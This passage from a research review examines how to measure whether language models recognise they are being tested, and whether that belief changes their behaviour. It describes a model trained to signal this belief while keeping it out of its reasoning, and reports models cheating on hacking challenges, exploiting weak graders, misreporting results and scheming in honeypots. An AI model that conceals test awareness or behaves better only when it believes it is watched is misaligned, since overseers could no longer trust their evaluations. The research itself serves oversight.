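The best remedy is to use real transcripts from the judge's own model family, but an unreleased model may not have any. For such cases, the researchers adapted a method that gene-expression research uses to remove differences between batches of measurements. They group the real transcripts by type (chat or agentic) and by the family of the model that wrote them. Within each group, they subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation. They then rescale the results to the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores for its own family. The final score is 90% the original score and 10%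 the adjusted one. They keep the adjusted share low because some groups are too small to give reliable means.

For example, suppose a judge gives a real chat written by GPT a score of 1.0. The mean for its group is 0.7, the mean for the judge's own family is 0.5, and both standard deviations are 0.3. The chat is one standard deviation above its group's mean, so its adjusted score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and its final score is 0.98.

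The correction raised the AUROC by between 0.03 and 0.07 and brought it closer to the figure for the judge's own family. Some of this gain may come just from breaking ties. With at most five yes-or-no answers per transcript, many scores are equal, and the correction changes only the scores of real transcripts. In the example, a test transcript that also scored 1.0 would keep its score, so the tie would become a correct ranking. The researchers call the correction pragmatic and give no bounds on its error.

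Even with a perfect correction, the measurement would depend on two assumptions. The first is that asking the model about a test doesn't make it suspect one. If the question raises every score equally, the AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But the question might raise suspicion more for ambiguous transcripts than for obvious tests. The second assumption is that the model answers honestly, which *EvalDetectBench* did not test. The paper treats its results as an upper bound on awareness, on the grounds that a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

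### Looking for remarks

Counting remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning avoids the risk of suggesting the idea to the model, because nobody asks it a question. The remarks also come from the run under study rather than a separate exchange. The main weakness of this method is that a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

Donnelly and colleagues give the figures behind the comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, while the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Measured by the remarks alone, awareness would appear to have fallen by almost four fifths. The higher identification rate does not establish that awareness during the task rose, because the newer model may only have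 become better at recognizing tests when asked.

Models' remarks about being tested can be too rare to analyze in much depth. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They sampled three answers from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for changing strategy because of the test, with instructions to pick the lower score when in doubt. At least 93.9% of every model's answers scored 0, and for Nemotron the figure was 99.83%.

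A single rate of remarks may also combine largely unrelated thoughts. Donnelly and colleagues had their judge separate remarks that a prompt looks like a test question from remarks that the user may be trying to test the model. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the open model Qwen3.5-27B made the first kind of remark 34.5% of the time and never made the second. On a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, it made the first kind 6.0% of the time and the second 29.5%. The comparison of Qwen3-32B's runs showed that the two kinds can go with very different behavior.

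### The probability of a remark that the model did not write

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and using those probabilities to pick one. Counting the model's remarks about being tested uses only the tokens it happened to pick. Aranguri, of the company Goodfire, instead calculates how likely the model was to make such a remark, whether or not it did.

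The method adds a fixed sentence, "The user might be testing", after each sentence of the model's reasoning. At each point, it multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the added sentence, which gives the chance that the model would have written that sentence there. The run's score is the highest of these values.

Aranguri used this score to separate prompts in a safety benchmark called Fortress from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For the model Kimi K2.5, the score gave an AUROC of 0.79 with one run per prompt, while counting remarks gave 0.75 even with 100 runs per prompt. At the very start of the reasoning, before the model had written anything, the score already gave 0.74, and a different sentence, "This is clearly a test", gave 0.83. Researchers can therefore check whether a new test looks realistic by scoring its prompts without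 generating any runs.

Aranguri's most important result for causal analysis is that whether a particular run contained a remark explained only 0.4% of the variance in its score, while whether the prompt produced a remark in any of 100 runs explained 24.9%. Suspicion may therefore depend mostly on the prompt, and which runs mention it may be due to chance. If so, comparing runs of the same question with and without a remark, as in the OLMo study of refusals, does not compare a model that holds the belief with one that lacks it. Any gap would have another cause, perhaps the remark itself, which may change what the model writes next. Alternatively, the belief may vary between runs in a way this score fails to detect.

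The measurement depends on which sentence is chosen. On Fortress, only 13.3% of the sentences that a judge flagged as remarks began with "The user might be testing". The probability of that sentence correlated at 0.59 with the probability of "This is clearly a test", but at only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario", which Kimi also writes. Aranguri spent a few hours looking for a sentence that would show the opposite belief, that the situation is real, but has not found one so far because models seldom say this clearly. The method also assumes that a model becomes more likely to mention a test when it suspects one. A model that has learned not to mention tests might give all such sentences a low probability even when it suspects one.

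### Reading the activations

A probe uses the model's activations, so it doesn't require the model to report its belief. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of short prompts. They told the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then took the difference between the model's activations for the two prompts and averaged it across the pairs. This average gives a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

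The probe was tested on how well it separated MASK prompts from WildChat prompts. A model computes in successive stages called layers, and the probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models. It was much lower at other layers. In the OLMo models it fell below chance at several layers, and in Nemotron it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance after that.

Heidari and colleagues checked whether the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were also the ones on which the model remarked about a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was lower than the highest for random directions. On average, though, the two signs rose together. After the first stage of training on example answers, the probe separated the prompts better in both OLMo models, and the models made more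 remarks about tests.

The low correlation is weak evidence of a gap between the model's belief and its remarks. All the prompts in this comparison came from MASK, so all were tests, and nearly all the answers scored 0. With so little variation in either measure, the comparison could easily have missed a real connection. The correlation could also be low because the probe was measuring something other than the belief.

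Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, gives a reason to suspect that probes for this belief detect a prompt's layout instead. Test prompts tend to have a recognizable layout, such as a question with four lettered options, while chat messages do not. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, to separate benchmark questions from users' messages, and then had another model rewrite the users' messages as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. Rewriting the users' messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed how the probe classified them.

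Devbunova then trained a second probe on tests and real messages in both layouts. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests and correctly classified all the conversational test prompts. This is a clear improvement, but these examples came from the same four collections as the training data, so the probe may have learned to identify the collections instead. The conversational "tests" were also opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, which a model may not take for tests.

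Differences in layout may also affect earlier findings. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* and found that awareness rises with size along a power law. If their test prompts also had a distinctive layout, the curve may partly show that larger models represent layout more clearly. Heidari and colleagues built their probe without benchmark questions, but they tested it on MASK and WildChat, which also differ from each other in layout and subject matter.

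### A model trained to mark its belief

To check whether a probe detects the belief, researchers need to know what the model believed on each prompt. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get this information by building a *model organism*, a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. Theirs adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it believes a prompt is a test, but does not mention the test in its reasoning.

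They first had GPT-4.1 write 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add the sign whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents. The model learned to produce the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and whether to use the sign, so its belief was still visible in its reasoning.

In the next stage, another model edited these transcripts to remove all such reasoning while changing as little else as possible. Donnelly and colleagues trained the model to imitate the edited versions. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the better one. In some pairs, the worse answer included the reasoning about tests. In others, it also had the sign where it didn't belong or lacked it where it belonged.

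After this training, the model rarely mentioned tests, except on capability benchmarks, where it still remarked on test questions in up to 20% of runs. How often it used the sign varied widely between datasets. When a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) identified it as an X100 model, it used the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions, 14.8% of WildChat prompts, and 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

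To see what the sign was tracking, Donnelly and colleagues compared it with the original Qwen model's remarks on the same 3,176 prompts. They measured association with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Tau was 0.42 for remarks that a prompt looked like a test question and −0.09 for remarks that suspected the user's intent. The sign therefore marks one kind of evaluation awareness, recognizing exam-like questions, and is slightly less likely to appear when the original model suspected a trap.

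Prompt layout can't fully explain when the sign appears, though the model might have learned to attach the sign partly to layout because the second stage of training used benchmark prompts where the sign appeared and WildChat prompts where it did not. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign's rate on MMLU fell from 99.7% to 0.1%. When it stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. Telling the model that it was in deployment had much less effect, leaving the rate on MMLU at 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues note that a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at the same time.

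The sign failed in a set of office scenarios that tempt a model to act against its employer, the kind of scenario that matters most for studies of misconduct. The model used the sign in only 0.4% of runs even when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated. These scenarios look very different from its training prompts.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three ways of reading activations could predict the sign before it appeared:

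- They tried ten linear probes. The best one used the difference between the original model's average activations in reasoning that mentioned a test and in reasoning that did not.
- The Jacobian Lens translates activations partway through the model into words. It replaces the remaining layers with an average estimate of how they would transform a small change. The score depends on how much probability the resulting words give to terms about evaluation compared with terms about deployment.
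- An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into it. Here the question was whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

The researchers built all three methods on the original Qwen model so that none would contain information about what the sign meant. The AUROC here is the chance that a run with the sign scores higher than a run without it from the same dataset. The table shows the best version of each method, applied to the activations from just before the model starts to reason.

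| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (prompts for studying awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (prompts for studying awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method did well throughout, and on Triggers none was distinguishable from guessing. Even the good results on BBH mean little, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The medians are also slightly too high, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of many versions after seeing the results. The oracle's special training seems to have added little, since the same model without it reached a median of 0.580 when they picked its best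 version in the same way.

One of the ten probes used a direction from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Heidari and colleagues used the same 16 pairs of prompts, and in their six models a direction of this kind separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. In Donnelly's model, it predicted the sign with a median of 0.485, about the same as guessing. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but this result is what we would expect if the direction responds to how test prompts look rather than to whether the model has recognized a test. The direction still has some meaning, since adding it to the activations changed how often the model used the sign.

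The methods may do better on other models. Training may have changed how this model represents tests, which would make methods built on the original model less effective. In other respects the task was easy, because the model relied on obvious cues and had learned to indicate its belief with a symbol. The belief would probably be harder to measure in a model that conceals it completely.

### Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.2

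Developers already publish measurements based on a model's internal activations. Anthropic had an investigator review each transcript from its automated behavioral audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, using interpretability tools that translate activations into a readable form. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The result also applies outside the organizations with access to Mythos because the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

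The 43% includes only audits in which the model treated the situation as a test and let "that awareness shape a substantive choice", according to the definition in Anthropic's system card, the document that reports its tests of the model. A score from 2 to 5 means that the evidence is weak, or that the awareness is present but not connected to anything the model does. The remaining 57% of transcripts may therefore include many in which the model believed it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

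The score combines the belief (B) with its influence on behavior (Y). A single transcript is weak evidence of that causal influence, because the readouts may link a thought about testing to a choice the model would have made anyway.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction or size. The invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that 43% of audits contain the belief and that, without it, the model commits misconduct 10% of the time. If the belief lowers misconduct to 1%, the audits will show a rate of 6.1%. If the belief raises misconduct to 30%, they will show 18.6%. The first result makes the model look safer than it is when it takes a situation for real, and the second makes it look more dangerous, yet the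 prevalence of the belief is 43% in both.

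## What do models do when they are told they are being tested?

To find out how the belief affects a model's behavior, researchers have to change the belief and compare the results. The simplest way is to add the sentence "This is a test" to a random half of the runs. The difference in behavior between the two halves estimates the sentence's average effect.

The effect of telling a model that it is being tested may not equal the effect of the belief, because telling it may change the belief in only some runs. In the invented office experiment, 20% of the runs without a threat contain the belief. If telling the model raises that share to 60%, misconduct falls from 8.2% to 4.6%. That is a drop of 3.6 percentage points, although acquiring the belief lowers misconduct by 9 points, from 10% to 1%.

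The sentence may also affect behavior without changing the model's belief that it is being tested, for example by reminding the model of the rules. If it changed no beliefs but cut misconduct by 44% both in runs with the belief and in runs without it, the researchers would see the same drop. Researchers can use instrumental variables to estimate the effect of the belief from experiments like this, but they must assume that the sentence affects behavior only through the belief.

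In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges and tested the effect of adding instructions to solve them legitimately. The harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although cheating increased in four models. The instructions probably worked mostly by telling the models what was allowed rather than by changing whether they thought they were in a test, since hunting for a hidden flag already looks like an exercise.

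### One line about a benchmark

A *honeypot* is a situation built to tempt a model to misbehave. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment with one honeypot in which some runs began with an extra line, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% of runs with it. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

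cheema found this kind of estimate missing from Anthropic's system card, which concerns the same underlying model. cheema calls a model "evaluation invariant" if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this kind of consistency in its published constitution for Claude, but Fable 5.2 fell well short of it in this honeypot.

The result comes from a single, atypical environment. On peralice's honeypot benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0% of the time in almost every environment, and only two produced a substantial number of cheating runs. The extra line can't lower a rate that is already zero, so the test had to use an environment where the model cheated. Cost also limited the test to one added line, chosen from an earlier post as the most telling. peralice calls the work very tentative because it was done in a couple of days.

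The post was originally titled "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid". After a comment by Tim Hua, peralice changed the title and wrote that they were no longer so sure this was true. The results give some reason for doubt. The extra line removed most of the cheating, but a model that already suspected a test in every run would have learned little from it. The model may not have suspected a test in many of those runs, or it may have, and the line mattered because it specified what the benchmark measures. OpenAI has found that naming a test's objective matters more than announcing a test.

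Fable 5.1's small change is also ambiguous. The model may behave much the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, it may have already recognized the honeypot, or it may have ignored the line telling it that it was being tested.

Other observations in the post suggest that Fable 5.2 often recognizes honeypots without being told. It cheated on about 10% of runs across the whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, it exploited the flaws. In some honeypot runs it also misreported the numbers its code used. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, the honeypots made it look more honest than it is, though one ordinary task is weak evidence.

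Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* describes honeypots planted in four real codebases, where models had been given goals that conflicted with their task. Models that recognized the test usually schemed less, but some schemed anyway. The study did not randomize whether models recognized the test, so the runs in which they did may have differed in other ways.

### A notice that moved two models in opposite directions

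Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, studied refusals rather than cheating in a honeypot. The paper reports 32,170 runs across three phases, though the phases it describes add up to 31,370. In the main experiment of the first phase, eight models answered 500 prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, safety and common misconceptions. Each model answered every prompt under several system prompts. One was neutral ("You are a helpful assistant"). Another began "Note: this is an evaluation" and said that safety researchers would review the response and that it would be compared with behavior in deployment.

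Running each prompt both with and without the notice serves the same purpose as random assignment, because the two sets of runs contain identical prompts. The notice did not detectably change any model's overall refusal rate. Across the five closed models, the change was +0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +2.3). However, half of the prompts were arithmetic problems or trivia questions, which models hardly ever refuse, so those prompts could not have shown an effect.

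The second phase used prompts that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had labeled as either written for a test or taken from real use. Six models answered 100 prompts of each kind, with and without the notice. The notice again changed the average refusal rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The kind of prompt made a much larger difference. Models refused the test prompts 7.5 to 13.0 points more often than the prompts from real use, and for five of the six models this gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under the neutral system prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 18% of the test prompts and 2% of the others.

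This gap is an association, not the effect of a randomized cue. About half of the test prompts were written to probe alignment, and these may ask for things a model would refuse in any setting. Devbunova's work on probes suggests that the layout of test prompts may also matter. Jonnalagadda therefore attributes the gap to the content or format of the prompts and does not claim that the models recognized a test.

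Averages can also hide opposing changes. In the second phase, the notice seemed to make Qwen3-235B refuse alignment prompts more often and capability prompts less often, and these changes roughly canceled out. The third phase therefore used only alignment prompts, 297 for Opus 4.7 and Qwen3 and 100 for each of the other models.

| Model | Change in refusals with the notice (points) | 95% interval |
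|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.7 | −10.4 to −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.4 | +1.4 to +9.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +5.0 | −1.0 to +12.0 |
| Kimi K2 | +3.0 | −5.0 to +11.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | −6.0 to +6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.0 | −5.0 to +3.0 |

The notice made Opus 4.7 refuse less and Qwen3 refuse more, and the intervals for both effects exclude zero. The other four models showed no clear change, partly because they answered fewer prompts. DeepSeek's estimate, for example, is almost as large as Qwen3's.

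Jonnalagadda also tested each of the notice's three claims alone: that this is an evaluation, that safety researchers will review the response, and that it will be compared with deployment. No claim alone had a detectable effect on any model. The three estimates added up to −7.7 points for Opus 4.7 and +5.1 for Qwen3, close to the effects of the full notice. Each claim may contribute a little, but the study was too small to detect effects of a few points, and it did not test the claims in pairs.

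The effect of the full notice is not a measure of the belief's effect, because the mention of deployment might act as an instruction to answer normally. That could explain why Opus 4.7 refused less. The belief would be a more natural explanation if the bare statement "this is an evaluation" had produced the whole effect, but it did not.

Opus 4.7's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. In a separate first-phase experiment that recorded the models' reasoning, the notice cut its refusal rate from 58.5% to 24.6% on 65 safety prompts where the model never mentioned a test. In the main first-phase experiment, the same notice left its refusal rate on 125 safety prompts unchanged. Jonnalagadda attributes the missing effect to averaging over other kinds of prompt. But the effect is also missing when safety prompts are considered alone, so some other difference between the two experiments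 was probably responsible.

### The same question in six languages

The experiments above were in English. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* whether a test announcement also changes refusals in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They tested four open models: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Sarvam-M, which is built for Indic languages. Each model received 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in all six languages, and every request appeared with each of five openings, for 47,880 responses in total. A judge model decided which responses were refusals without seeing the opening or the name of the tested model.

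The plainest opening described the model only as a helpful assistant. The others added a note, and the table shows how much each note raised refusals, averaged over models and languages.

| Added note | Harmful requests (points) | Harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the product | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
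| A machine-style tag that names a safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A statement that this is a formal, scored safety test | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The last note raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and clearly in 23. The average rise was 14.4 points in the Indic languages and 10.6 in English, but Gemma's refusals rose less in every Indic language than in English. In Telugu and Kannada, Gemma already refused more than 90% of harmful requests without any note, which left little room for a rise.

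An announced test can also hide differences between languages. With the plain opening, Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% of harmful requests in English but only 68.4% on average in the Indic languages. With the last note, the figures were 91.5% and 88.4%. A developer who ran only the announced test would see a gap of about 3 points instead of more than 12.

Refusals rose consistently in the Indic study, whereas Jonnalagadda's notice moved two models in opposite directions. The models, requests and settings all differed, but the wording may be the main reason. The strongest note in the Indic study says that the test is about whether the model complies with harmful requests, and that unsafe responses count as failures. This is close to an instruction to refuse, so it would probably increase refusals even in a model whose behavior doesn't depend on whether it thinks it is being tested.

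The two notes about logging make a better comparison, because neither mentions a test and both say that someone records the responses. Refusals of harmful requests were 4.6 points higher when the note mentioned a safety team (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7), and they were higher in all 24 combinations. But a company's safety team may review real conversations too, so the comparison shows that models respond to safety oversight, which is related to the belief that they are being tested but distinct from it.

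The harmless requests help show whether a note makes models better at choosing what to refuse or just more cautious. Compared with the plain opening, the strongest note multiplied Qwen3-32B's odds of refusing by 3.45 for harmful requests and 1.86 for harmless ones. For Sarvam-M, the figures were 2.35 and 2.03, so the note increased that model's caution almost as much for harmless requests as for harmful ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indic languages, but by only 1.1 points in English.

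Garg and colleagues turned off reasoning in the two models that had a reasoning mode, so they could not check whether the models wrote about being tested. Their Telugu results are also less certain. A native speaker reviewed 320 of the judge's Telugu labels and disagreed with 68. In all 68 cases, the judge had labeled the response a refusal but the reviewer thought the model had complied.

### How much of an effect passes through the belief?

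A notice might change refusals because it convinces the model that it is being tested, or for some other reason. *Mediation analysis* is a way to estimate how much of the effect comes from each. It uses the potential outcomes from the office experiment, where B(a) is the belief the model would form in a run with the factor set to the value a.

The *natural direct effect* is the change in behavior from introducing the factor while leaving each run's belief as it would have been without the factor:

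Natural direct effect = mean of Y(1, B(0)) − mean of Y(0, B(0))

The *natural indirect effect* keeps the factor in place and changes only the belief, from what it would have been without the factor to what it is with it:

Natural indirect effect = mean of Y(1, B(1)) − mean of Y(1, B(0))

When we add the two, the mean of Y(1, B(0)) cancels and the total effect remains.

In the office experiment, the factor is the threat. The mean of Y(1, B(0)) is the misconduct rate if the model received the threat but formed the belief only as often as it does without one, in 20% of runs. That rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4%. The natural direct effect is 16.4 − 8.2 = +8.2 points, and the natural indirect effect is 5.6 − 16.4 = −10.8 points. They sum to the total effect of −2.6 points. The threat by itself increases misconduct, but it also makes the model believe more often that it is being tested, which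 reduces misconduct by more.

The natural direct effect is smaller than the controlled direct effect of +10 points because the model holds the belief in a fifth of runs even without the threat, and the threat has little effect in those runs. The split also depends on the order of the changes, because the belief prevents more misconduct when the threat is present. If we change the belief first and then introduce the threat, the indirect part is −5.4 points and the direct part is +2.8.

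No run can reveal Y(1, B(0)), because a run that contains the threat forms whatever belief the threat produces. The calculation therefore needs several assumptions:

- Nothing unmeasured influences both the threat and the behavior, or both the threat and the belief. Randomizing the threat takes care of this.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both the belief and the behavior. Randomizing the threat doesn't ensure this, because wary runs may still both suspect tests and behave well.
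- The threat doesn't change anything else that in turn influences both the belief and the behavior. Suppose the threat makes the model read its instructions more closely, which both arouses suspicion and reminds it of the rules. Then the split fails even if researchers can measure how closely the model reads.

Researchers must also measure the belief accurately. If they use remarks about testing instead, the "indirect effect" covers only what passes through the remarks.

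### A mediation estimate that did not replicate

Jonnalagadda tested whether the notice affects refusals by causing models to remark on testing. In Qwen3, across the mixed prompts, the notice increased the share of runs with such remarks from 7.0% under the neutral system prompt to 45.0%.

The mediation analysis ran each prompt once with the notice and once without it, then compared two groups of safety prompts. In the first group, the model mentioned a test only when it saw the notice, and in the second it never mentioned one. If the notice changes refusals by leading the model to mention a test, the change should be larger in the first group. The estimate is the change in refusals in the first group minus the change in the second.

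In the first sample, the estimate was +0.222, with a 95% interval from +0.014 to +0.429. Refusals rose by about 24 points in the group where a remark appeared and by about 2 points in the group without one. Each group had about half of the prompts, so at face value the remarks accounted for about 11 points of the 13-point overall rise in refusals.

The result already warranted caution because it depended on what counted as a remark. An initial definition gave +0.199, with an interval that just included zero. Jonnalagadda then compared the judge's labels with human labels on 166 runs and revised the definition. The interval excluded zero only after this change.

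He then preregistered a replication, setting the analysis and the rule for success before collecting the data. On 200 new safety prompts, the estimate was −0.017, with an interval from −0.175 to +0.139. Refusals rose by about 20 points in the group with a remark and by about 22 points in the group without one. By his preset rule, the first finding failed to replicate, and Jonnalagadda treats it as a false positive. The interval does not rule out a modest effect of the remarks, but the second sample shows no sign of one.

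This comparison would not give a natural indirect effect even if it had replicated, as Jonnalagadda acknowledges. Nobody randomized the remarks, so whatever inclines the model to refuse may also make it mention a test. Aranguri also finds that chance may largely decide which runs contain a remark, so with only one run per condition, the runs with and without a remark may hardly differ in what the model believed.

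For the same reason, the null result is weak evidence about unverbalized awareness. Suppose the notice convinces the model in every run that it is being tested, this belief alone raises refusals from 48% to 68%, and the model mentions the test in a random half of those runs. Refusals will then rise by 20 points whether or not the model mentions the test, a pattern much like the replication's, and the estimate will be zero even though the belief causes the entire rise.

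A model's failure to mention a test is also only weak evidence that it missed the point of the notice. Kimi K2 mentioned a test in 2.6% of runs with the notice and 2.4% of runs without it, although the notice explicitly identified the run as an evaluation. Kimi had received that information, whether or not it used it. The record for Opus 4.7 is even less complete, because Anthropic's public interface gives only a summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model, and 42.5% of Opus 4.7's runs came with no reasoning at all. Jonnalagadda counted those runs as containing no mention of a test.

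The notice could have changed refusals in the replication without making Qwen3 believe it was being tested. For example, the mention of safety researchers could have made Qwen3 more careful. On the 92 prompts where Qwen3 didn't mention a test in either run, its refusal rate rose from 47.8% to 69.6%. An unstated belief that it was being tested could explain this rise, but so could the wording of the notice.

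## Can a randomly added hint isolate the effect of the belief?

Researchers can estimate the effect of the belief with a method from economics, which divides the change in behavior caused by the hint by the change in belief caused by the hint. The method rests on several assumptions, and the hardest to defend for language models is that the hint affects behavior only through the belief.

A well-known use of the method concerns the Vietnam War, when the United States drafted men by lottery. Comparing veterans' earnings with other men's would be misleading, because men who volunteer may differ from other men in ways that affect earnings. Lottery numbers, however, were random. Suppose (with invented figures) that a draft-eligible number lowered average earnings by $400 and raised the chance of serving by 20 percentage points. If the number affected earnings only through military service, serving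 reduced earnings by $400 / 0.20 = $2,000 per man. The lottery number is an *instrument*, a randomized variable that shifts the cause under study and affects the outcome only through that cause.

In an experiment on a model, the instrument is the hint (Z), which may announce a test or describe the situation as real. It shifts the belief (B), which in turn shifts the behavior (Y). The estimated effect of the belief is

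(E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[B | Z=1] − E[B | Z=0])

where E[Y | Z=1] is the average behavior in runs with the hint, and the other terms follow the same pattern. In the invented office experiment without a threat, announcing a test raised the belief from 20% to 60% of runs and lowered misconduct from 8.2% to 4.6%. The ratio is −3.6 / 0.40 = −9 points, which is exactly the belief's true effect in that example.

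Economists often have to search for something random to use as an instrument, whereas researchers who study models can simply randomize the hint.

### Whose effect the ratio measures

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, explain the ratio by sorting people according to how they would respond to the instrument. In the office experiment, the model holds the belief with or without the hint in 20% of runs, lacks it either way in 40%, and forms it only with the hint in the other 40%. If the hint affects behavior only through the belief, it can't change behavior in the first two groups, so the whole drop of 3.6 points must come from the third. The average drop in that group is therefore 3.6 / 0.4 = 9 points.

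Imbens and Angrist (1994) call this quantity the *local average treatment effect*, where "local" means that it covers only the runs in which the hint changes the model's belief. In other runs, the model suspects a test with or without the hint, and the quantity doesn't measure how it would behave in those runs if it believed the situation was real. Those runs may matter most to a developer who wants to know what the model does outside tests.

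When the office scenario contains a threat, 80% of runs already hold the belief, so announcing a test can change it in at most 20%. A hint that the situation is real can change it in some of the others. Suppose that such a hint lowers the belief from 80% to 30%. Misconduct then rises from 5.6% to 14.6%, and dividing this change by the change in belief gives an effect of 9.0 / −0.50 = −18 points. If the belief has the same effect in the runs that the hint didn't change, removing it everywhere would raise misconduct to 5.6 + 0.8 × 18 = 20%. The same calculation without the threat gives 8.2 + 0.2 × 9 = 10%. The threat therefore adds 10 points when the model takes the situation for real, an effect that was hidden in the original experiment.

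### When the hint barely changes the belief

The method fails if the hint doesn't change the belief, and it is very unreliable if the change is small. Economists call such a hint a *weak* instrument. An instrument's strength depends heavily on the prompts. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a sign to its answers when it believes it is being tested, then added "You are currently undergoing capability evaluation" to its system prompt. On HarmBench, this raised the sign's rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. On MMLU, the rate was already 99.7% without the hint and rose only to 99.9%.

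To illustrate the difference, suppose that the sign tracks the belief perfectly and that researchers want the belief's effect on a behavior that occurs in about half of runs. They run each prompt once with the statement and once without it. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the ratio would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With MMLU's 13,937 questions, the standard error would be about 300 points, although the sample is 35 times larger. (Both figures treat the runs as independent and ignore error in the measured shift in belief.)

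Donnelly and colleagues also report accuracy on three benchmarks under this statement and under the opposite one, "You are not currently being evaluated". They did not calculate the ratio, but it can be calculated from their figures. The ratios in the table are based on rounded figures and, again, on the assumption that the sign is a perfect measure of the belief.

| Benchmark | Statement | Change in sign (points) | Change in accuracy (points) | Ratio (points) |
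|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Being evaluated | +0.2 | −0.3 | −150 |
| MMLU | Not being evaluated | −99.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Being evaluated | −0.1 | −0.7 | +700 |
| TruthfulQA | Not being evaluated | −99.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| BBH | Being evaluated | +20.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BBH | Not being evaluated | −62.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

Accuracy can't change by more than 100 points, so changes of −150 and +700 points are impossible. On TruthfulQA, the first of these statements changed how often the sign appeared by the equivalent of one question out of 817, and in the wrong direction. The statement that the model was not being evaluated is a strong instrument on the same questions, and it suggests that the belief has almost no effect on accuracy.

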